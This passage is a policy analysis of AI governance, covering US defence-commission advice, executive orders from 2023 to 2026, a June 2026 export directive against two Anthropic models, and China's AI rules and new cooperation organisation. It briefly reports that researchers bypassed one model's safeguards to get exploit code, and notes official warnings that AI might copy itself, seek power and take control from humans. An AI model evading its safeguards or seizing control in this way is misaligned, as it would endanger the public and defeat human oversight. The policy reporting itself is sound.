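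Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* disputed the humanitarian argument. The user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target and so may not know whom or what it will strike. The commission had discussed unpredictability mainly as a risk of escalating conflict, and the article argued that the commission should have said more about the danger to civilians. The disagreement is largely about whether one authorization at the start of an attack is enough human judgment. The commission accepted part of the objection by recommending more frequent authorization in cities, but it left the details to designers and commanders.

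The commission left room for arms control of particular technologies once states could verify compliance, and it asked the Defense and Energy departments to develop ways to do so. One idea was for a weapon to keep records of its operation that inspectors could authenticate. If inspectors suspected a breach, they would check a sample of these records without seeing the rest of the weapon's software.

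### Nuclear weapons and talks with rivals

The commission wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. It accepted that AI could help with early warning, such as by catching false alarms, but worried that a state might let a machine order a launch. Public reports indicated that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to say that their government would make such a promise.

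Nobody could verify this promise either, yet the commission thought it worth having. It reasoned that a country has less incentive to build a risky launch system if it is confident that its rivals are not building one. The commission called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but it is closer to the second version of the earlier example, where a statement alone can help by building trust. The commission acknowledged one exception, which is that a government might automate regardless of any promise if it trusts machines more than its own officers to carry out a launch order.

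The nuclear promise also required no change in US policy, which already reserved the decision for the president. An autonomous weapons ban would have meant giving up weapons the armed forces wanted. This difference explains much of why the commission accepted an unverifiable promise on nuclear weapons but dismissed one on autonomous weapons. The commission also saw a diplomatic use for the nuclear promise. If Russia or China refused to make it, the United States was to lead an international campaign condemning them.

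The commission's proposals for talks came closer to limiting competition. It wanted to add AI's effect on crisis stability (the chance that a crisis passes without anyone feeling pressure to attack first) to the existing US–Russian security dialogue. It also wanted a similar dialogue with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade. The talks might lead to an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between US and Soviet ships. The countries might also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would sacrifice some speed to avoid an accidental war by preventing escalation in certain situations unless a human intervened.

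The commission was willing to share some safety technology with Russia and China. In the 1970s the United States had given the Soviet Union technology for locks that prevent unauthorized people from arming a nuclear weapon. The commission wanted research into similar locks for autonomous weapons and thought it might be sensible to share them. It did not know whether anyone could build such a lock for AI without also making the weapon much more effective, and advised deciding case by case whether to share.

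### How advice became law

The commission issued recommendations throughout its work and timed them to the congressional calendar. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) came out in March, shortly after the president's budget request, while Congress was considering the next year's spending. It included draft legislation, and the final report also came with draft laws and executive orders. Bajraktari told Defense Daily that commissioners would spend their last six months trying to get specific proposals into the next defence act.

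The defence authorization act was well suited to small proposals because Congress passes one every year and can include measures that would not get a vote on their own. It can create an office, order a study or permit a programme, but the money usually has to come from a separate spending law.

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2021 became law on 1 January 2021, when the Senate overrode President Trump's veto. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October* reports that the commission counted more than 19 of its own recommendations in the act. These came from its earlier reports, since the final one was still two months away.

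Congress adopted parts of the commission's final report in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022. CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a set of comments by analysts at a Washington think tank, lists new investments in AI, career paths for digital staff, a recruiting officer for digital talent and a trial of faster purchasing. The analysts regretted that Congress had left out the Digital Service Academy, stronger recruitment measures and more money for research infrastructure. Congress also set up a commission on biotechnology modeled on the AI commission.

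Chip policy took longer and involved much more money. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 had authorized subsidies for chip factories without funding them. In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided $52.7 billion for the industry, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, slightly more than the commission had estimated. The commission was only partly responsible for this. Senators had introduced a chip bill in June 2020, and support for subsidies spread beyond people who followed AI policy after a chip shortage stopped car production in 2021. In October 2022 the government also restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. These restrictions were close to what the commission had proposed.

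### The figure of 190 laws

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, stated that over 190 laws in 2021 contained the commission's recommendations. It credited an article in Wired and did not list the laws. The number cannot be a count of federal statutes. The defence act for 2022, which President Biden signed on 27 December 2021, was the 81st public law of the Congress that had opened that January. The total is still well short of 190 after adding the bills from the previous Congress that became law in the first weeks of the year.

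The figure is more likely a count of separate provisions, perhaps including some in bills that had not passed. Commissions often count this way. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021), a similar cybersecurity panel, announced that 27 provisions of a single defence act drew on 25 of its recommendations. The NDIA (2021), a defence industry association, named the US Innovation and Competition Act, which only the Senate ever passed, among the measures that had adopted the AI commission's advice.

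The Batch also reported a smaller, more easily traced figure from a former commission spokesperson, who said that 19 recommendations had entered the defence act for 2021. This roughly matches the commission's own count. Neither figure measures importance, since a recommendation to write a report counts the same as one to create an agency.

### Safety advice and competition advice compared

| Recommendation | Main purpose | What followed |
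|---|---|---|
| About $35 billion for chip manufacturing | Competition | $39 billion in incentives in 2022 |
| Export controls with allies on chip-making equipment | Competition | US controls in 2022, Japanese and Dutch ones in 2023 |
| Digital Service Academy | Competition | Left out of the defence act for 2022 |
| A new type of testing for AI systems | Safety | Further studies and proposals |
| Public statement that only humans authorize nuclear use | Safety | A US commitment to human control in the Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 |
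| Similar promises from Russia and China | Safety | A joint US–Chinese statement in November 2024 |
| Talks with Russia on AI and crisis stability | Safety | Washington suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| Shared standards for military AI | Safety | A non-binding US declaration in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed |

The competition proposals did better overall, though not uniformly. The largest successes were in chips, where the commission's aims matched those of manufacturers and of legislators who wanted factories in their states. The shared computing the commission wanted for researchers arrived more slowly. The national programme that now provides it has 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

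Some of the safety proposals were harder to carry out than those Congress could fund itself, such as building a factory, because they depended on other governments, such as Russia's, agreeing to negotiate. The safety measures that succeeded were mostly statements, and the US statement on nuclear weapons largely repeated existing policy.

The commission's recommendations on testing, which needed no foreign consent, also had modest results. The CNAS analysts noted that the defence act for 2022 asked for a report on autonomy software in major weapons, with an emphasis on safety and security. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) took up the commission's call for a new type of testing, which the commission had called a priority two years earlier. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that the military certify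 AI systems before it awards a contract. Suppliers would have to document how they had tested a system, its known failures and its appropriate uses. The commission had suggested similar documentation in 2021.

The commission addressed its testing advice to agencies that buy and use AI, so even full adoption would have reached companies mainly through government contracts and left most private AI development unaffected. A developer would have had no new duty to test a powerful model before releasing it to the public.

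## US executive policy from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 imposed a legal duty on private developers concerning their most powerful models, and President Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can bind a company only through a power that Congress has already granted, and a later president can revoke it. Trump began by removing rules on AI, but in June 2026 he set up a voluntary review of new models. Ten days later, his administration ordered one company to cut off its foreign users within 90 minutes.

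### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training or planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. This was ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and by outside estimates no model had reached it in 2023. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Companies did not have to pass a test or wait for permission before releasing a model.

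The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law best known for letting the president require factories to fill military orders first. The act also lets the government demand information from companies to study the industries that national defence relies on. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics argued that Congress meant the act for defence production, not for standing oversight of commercial software. The order's defenders could answer that a model able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is a defence matter, and no court settled the question.

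The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the act to make developers report. In September the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized it when Biden left office. The draft had no legal force, so the reporting requirement depended on the order alone. A final regulation would probably have stayed in force until the department repealed it through a public procedure.

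### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of others. He needed no vote or public consultation to do so, whereas the EU took almost eight months to postpone some dates in the AI Act. On 23 January, Trump signed an order that made American dominance in AI the goal and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

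The AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Agencies were to remove rules that hinder AI, speed up permits for data centres and help companies export American chips, models and software as a package. The plan treats safety mostly as a matter of national security and creates no duties for developers. It calls for federal evaluations of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for research into how models work and how to control them.

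One aim of the plan was to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union. The plan complained that many efforts in these bodies favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directed the State and Commerce departments to use American membership to promote lighter rules and oppose authoritarian influence. The United States would therefore remain a member of these bodies but resist much of their work, as it had done that February when it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement.

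### The testing centre and its agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, continued after the 2023 order ended. The Commerce Department had set it up in November 2023 inside NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on national security risks and the study of foreign AI systems.

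CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Tanner and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, but the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they did not provide for publishing the test results. They also did not cover every frontier developer. Hale reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) that the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for review in June 2026.

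These agreements have outlasted the legal reporting requirement that Biden imposed. Revoking the order did not end them because they depend on the companies' consent, and the new administration also wanted the information. Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI cannot stop a release, and a developer can withdraw.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which revived federal review of powerful AI models on a voluntary basis. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The final order allows 30 days for review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* links the reduction to industry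 objections.

Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides at what level a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
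3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen their defences early.

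The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers two days of access still complies with the order. The period runs before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Section 3 also rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or any other duty to get approval before release. Just Security noted that to go further, Trump would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

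Biden's threshold was based on the number of calculations used in training, which a company can estimate before training starts, while the NSA's is based on what a model can do. Capability is a better measure of danger, since a small model may be good at hacking and a large one poor at it, but testers need at least a partly trained model to measure it. Outsiders also cannot see where the NSA's threshold is. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that developers would have little chance to contest a designation when the record is classified and the order sets no standard for it. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a pathogen would fall outside the review.

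It is also unclear who would do the testing. Tanner and colleagues note that the order never mentions testing directly, gives NIST only a consultative role, and leaves open whether the new reviews will connect with CAISI's.

### The export control directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 9 June Anthropic had released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who had sat on the national security commission, told federal officials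 about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply, under threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

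Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. It later reported that every other model it tried, including a smaller one of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but independent security experts made a similar argument in an open letter, and the government published no evidence against it. If they were right, the directive did little to limit what attackers could do.

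### The legal authority and its weak points

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which controls goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Regulations under the act let the department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, and no previous order had covered every foreign national.

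Lawyers and legislators questioned the directive on three grounds:

- Using a model through a website may not be an export. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict such access at all. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would add remote access to the 2018 act, according to ModernAction's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, which suggests that its sponsors doubt that the act already covers it.
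- The department may have skipped a required step. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act prescribes for controls on emerging technologies.
- The stated reason did not match the reported one. The letter cited a risk of "military-intelligence end use" and did not mention the jailbreak. The four members asked for the facts behind that finding.

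No court ruled on any of this, because Anthropic complied and did not sue. A lawsuit would also have been difficult, because the 2018 act exempts decisions under it from the general statute on court review of federal agencies. A company is left with narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

On Abbott and colleagues' three scales, the directive differs sharply from both executive orders.

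| Scale | Biden's order of 2023 | Order 14409 | Directive of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High for reporting, none for testing | None for developers | High, with criminal and civil penalties |
| Precision | High: thresholds in numbers of calculations | Low for outsiders: the threshold is classified | High on who loses access, very low on how to regain it |
| Delegation | Low: the Commerce Department collects the reports | Low: the NSA director designates models | Low: the department makes and applies the rule, with little court review |

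The government thus bound a developer the same day, without a new law or another state's agreement. It has no comparable power under domestic law over a Chinese developer's model, except to keep it out of the American market or away from American chips.

### How it ended

The directive lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 came back online the next day.

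The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. These promises are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while the government was deciding whether the company could sell its best product.

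The voluntary framework under Order 14409 did not yet exist when OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records OpenAI's view that this arrangement should not become the long-term default.

The White House finished that framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that remained open, including which models it covers and whether developers may also share those models with foreign governments.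 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary in name only.

That somewhat overstates the law, since a developer who refuses a review breaks no rule, but it is a fair description of the developer's choices. A company that declines now knows that the government can cut off customers who already depend on its model, at short notice and for an unknown time. A delay of up to 30 days before release seems minor by comparison. The threat would weaken if a court held that export law does not cover online access.

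Trump returned to voluntary commitments on 29 September, when he and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

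### How allies reacted

The directive treated Britain and Canada the same as Russia and Iran. It took effect as leaders were gathering for the G7 summit in Évian, France. Trump turned down Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request to exempt Britain. At the summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to the German broadcaster DW. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney concluded that relying too heavily on certain models leaves a country vulnerable, the business newspaper The Edge Singapore reported. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the directive showed that Washington regarded Europe as an enemy.

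RUSI, a British defence think tank, compared the American approach with the EU's in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The European Commission can also demand access to a model, but its powers are published in the AI Act, whereas the American threshold is secret. RUSI expected the cut-off to strengthen calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning models and computing that no foreign government can switch off, and to push other countries towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. A government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so a safety measure that drives users to such models could leave everyone with less control.

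### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The United States also sponsors international declarations, which deal mainly with supply chains and growth. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other inputs for AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes it as a coalition of trusted partners meant to compete with China. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding. India joined in February 2026, and ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a second summit in Washington in June, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

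The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June, when Fable 5 was still offline for European users. The EU signed even though European governments had just seen how quickly Washington could cut off their access. It needs chips and minerals whether or not one model is available. The declaration was non-binding, so it required little of the EU, but it also gave the EU no protection against another directive.

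In July the State Department invited bids for three Pax Silica projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, using money originally set aside under the CHIPS Act. The first would build a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the initiative is unfocused, centred on the United States and oddly composed, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean nonetheless considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

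The June summit also produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 others signed. They committed themselves to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The administration had objected to international bodies that promoted regulation, and the statement extends the Action Plan's aim to other states.

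Neither initiative deals much with model safety. Pax Silica's security concerns are about who controls the supply of chips and minerals, and accounts of the June statement mention no promise to test models, share information about incidents or hold back a dangerous release. A signatory can still pass a strict safety law, but doing so would go against a preference it had just endorsed.

### Bills before Congress

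A statute could give the government a power over frontier models that the next president cannot simply revoke. The White House's March 2026 proposal would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

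Requiring developers to have their models evaluated would go further than Order 14409, which lets them decline a review. Overriding state AI laws has some support in both parties. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

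## China's AI plans and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Like the United States, China has no general AI statute, but it controls its developers more tightly. Since August 2023, companies in China have in practice needed government clearance before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Officials mainly check the content of the chatbot's answers and pay much less attention to misuse by attackers or loss of control. Internationally, China has gone further than issuing declarations. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to official accounts, the treaty sets no rules for its members on the safety of AI models.

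### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. It set goals for three dates.

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the leading countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and rules in some fields |
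| 2025 | Major advances in theory, some technologies ahead of the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws, and the ability to assess and control safety |
| 2030 | World's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws and norms |

By the official count, China's core AI industry passed its 2030 target five years early. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts the industry's size at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, three times that year's target. The figure depends on which companies count as core, and officials have good reason to count generously. China is further from its technological goal. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of analyses from the Asia Society, reports that practitioners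 at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

The plan is mostly about research and industry, but it has a section of proposals on law and safety, none of which imposed a duty on developers. The State Council wanted studies of civil and criminal liability for harm caused by AI, a way to trace who was responsible, and a system to monitor risks and give early warning. It also wanted international research on "robot alienation", an undefined term that presumably refers to machines that no longer serve human purposes.

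The government partly met its legal target for 2025. It had issued binding rules on several kinds of AI service by then, but the general AI law that was on the State Council's legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 was not on the 2025 agenda.

### How the plan reaches provinces and companies

Ministries and provincial governments answer to the State Council, so they had to turn its national goals into plans of their own. The US national security commission could only advise, and its proposals needed a vote in Congress or a president's signature. China's industry ministry published a three-year action plan in December 2017. Shanghai alone aimed for an AI industry of 100 billion yuan by 2020, equal to two-thirds of the national target for the core industry, though the city may have counted different companies.

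Companies had no legal duty to follow the plan but stood to gain a lot from it. In November 2017 the science ministry chose four of them to lead national platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Local governments offer office space, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders. Companies often value the access most. Some local governments also want shares in start-ups, but companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

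Local officials also have a personal interest in the plan's success. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Attracting an AI company helps with the first three. Model safety affects their evaluation only where a failure might cause unrest, which helps explain why local governments compete to speed up AI development and rarely try to slow it.

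The system can mobilise money quickly, but it leads many places to back the same industry. The Shanghai conference featured more than 100 AI models in 2025 and far fewer a year later, after many developers had dropped out. The American commission's proposals moved more slowly and had to withstand public criticism, including a lawsuit over the commission's secrecy, whereas no Chinese group could have used the courts to open the drafting of the 2017 plan to the public.

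### Rules on algorithms, generative AI and labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the main binding rules together with other ministries:

- Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid companies to use algorithms to get users addicted or charge them unfair prices. Services able to shape public opinion must register their algorithms.
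- Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover AI-generated faces, voices and other media. Providers must verify users' identities and label material that could mislead the public.
- The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for the content their services produce, and require that content to reflect "core socialist values".
- Labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require a visible or audible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users.

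A generative AI service that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before opening to the public. By the end of 2024, 302 services had done so. Officials can test a model with their own questions and withhold registration if they dislike the answers, so registration works much like a licence. The EU's AI Act does not require a licence before release, and Trump's June 2026 order, by its own terms, cannot be used to create a licensing requirement.

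Technical guidance from 2024 set unusually exact requirements for the assessment. It told providers to prepare at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and to make sure it refused at least 95% of those tested. To prevent a provider from passing with a model that refused everything, it also capped refusals at 5% for a separate set of harmless questions. The guidance listed 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy, but not loss of control. A separate passage told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but set no test for any of these.

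On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the content rules rank high for obligation and precision. They are weaker on independent review, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) helps to write the rules, applies them and decides who has complied. A company that depends on the CAC's approval is also unlikely to sue it.

The generative AI measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. As under the EU's Act, a laboratory can develop and run a stronger model internally without triggering these duties. The measures also do not cover a foreign user who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it elsewhere, so they do little to stop someone abroad from using one for a cyberattack.

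China's legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. According to *网络安全法完成修改* (王 and 邢, 2025), the clause directs the state to support research, data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives regulators a mandate for stricter rules but does not specify what developers must test.

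### Loss of control in the voluntary framework

A national standards committee on cybersecurity gave loss of control more attention in its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. It warned that a future AI system might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The framework's second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and proposed grading risks by severity. The framework is voluntary and sets no level of ability at which a developer must stop training or withhold a model.

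The warning seems to have had little effect on developers so far. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules and rarely prioritize loss of control, although some safety institutions are paying more attention to it. This finding comes from conversations with unnamed insiders at one conference, so it may miss work that companies keep private. It is consistent with the rules, because a company whose registration depends on its model's answers about politics will test those answers first.

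Xi Jinping's speech at the same conference gave a different impression. A leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". If regulators take up Xi's concern, they could add tests for dangerous capabilities to their existing registration procedure. They would not need a new statute to do this, whereas the US government probably would.

Several Chinese developers blamed American export controls for weak testing. They argued that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners, so the United States would sell them more chips if it cared about safety. Testing does use computing power, but the same companies also want the controls lifted for commercial reasons, and nothing would oblige them to use the extra chips for safety.

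### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test systems according to their level of risk. It also opposes exclusive groups of states, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", an obvious reference to the American controls. China wanted developing countries to have a greater say, and supported talks within the UN on an international institution for AI. Two weeks later it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit.

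Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own plan. Li's plan called for shared infrastructure, common standards, help for developing countries, safety testing and the exchange of information about threats. It set no deadlines for states and created no duties.

China proposed the new organisation the same day, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join. In June 2026, Chinese officials said they were stepping up preparations, and the signing followed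 a month later.

### What the 29 states signed

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in the audience. Many of the signatories outranked those of the 2018 European declaration. *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (吴, 2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. The Laotian and Pakistani representatives were also foreign ministers, so they could sign a treaty without presenting documents to prove their authority.

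The Shanghai text also differs from a declaration in its purpose, which is to create an international organisation. China has treated it as a treaty that requires ratification. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and keeps AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

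Neither account mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or hold back a dangerous release, or any power for WAICO to inspect a member's laboratories. Short summaries can omit important clauses, but China would have had good reason to announce binding limits on AI if Russia, Brazil and 27 other states had accepted them.

A treaty can be binding and still require little on safety. Founding agreements typically oblige members to pay contributions, respect the organisation's legal status and follow its voting procedures. Rules on a dangerous technology may come later or in a separate treaty. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, took effect in 1957, but most states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. WAICO could develop similarly. Several people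 at the Shanghai conference told Graylin they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the nuclear agency's work, but they suggested linking it to the UN and did not necessarily have WAICO in mind.

China was the first country to ratify the agreement. The standing committee of the national legislature approved it on 6 November in a single-sentence decision (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reported that, three days later, the foreign ministry's spokesman said there were now 38 founding members and that China would keep working to get the organisation running.

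A "founding member" that has signed but not ratified the treaty is not yet bound to carry it out. Founding agreements usually take effect after a fixed number of ratifications. If this agreement set no number, every state that negotiated it would have to consent first, and a delay in one parliament could hold up the organisation for years.

### A voice for the South or an instrument of influence

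Xi presented WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These countries have good reason to complain. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), argues that developing countries are badly under-represented and that governance remains fragmented. Guterres told the conference that every nation "needs a seat at the table", and called WAICO a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative.

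That initiative had favoured an institution discussed within the UN, but WAICO is outside the UN. A second body with overlapping tasks may add to the fragmentation that the newspaper criticises. WAICO still attracted interest, partly because of its timing. In June, Washington had cut off all foreign users from two of Anthropic's models, and a month later China offered other countries training and open models. Xi promised cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa and 5,000 training places over five years. That is 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, so the training alone will change little.

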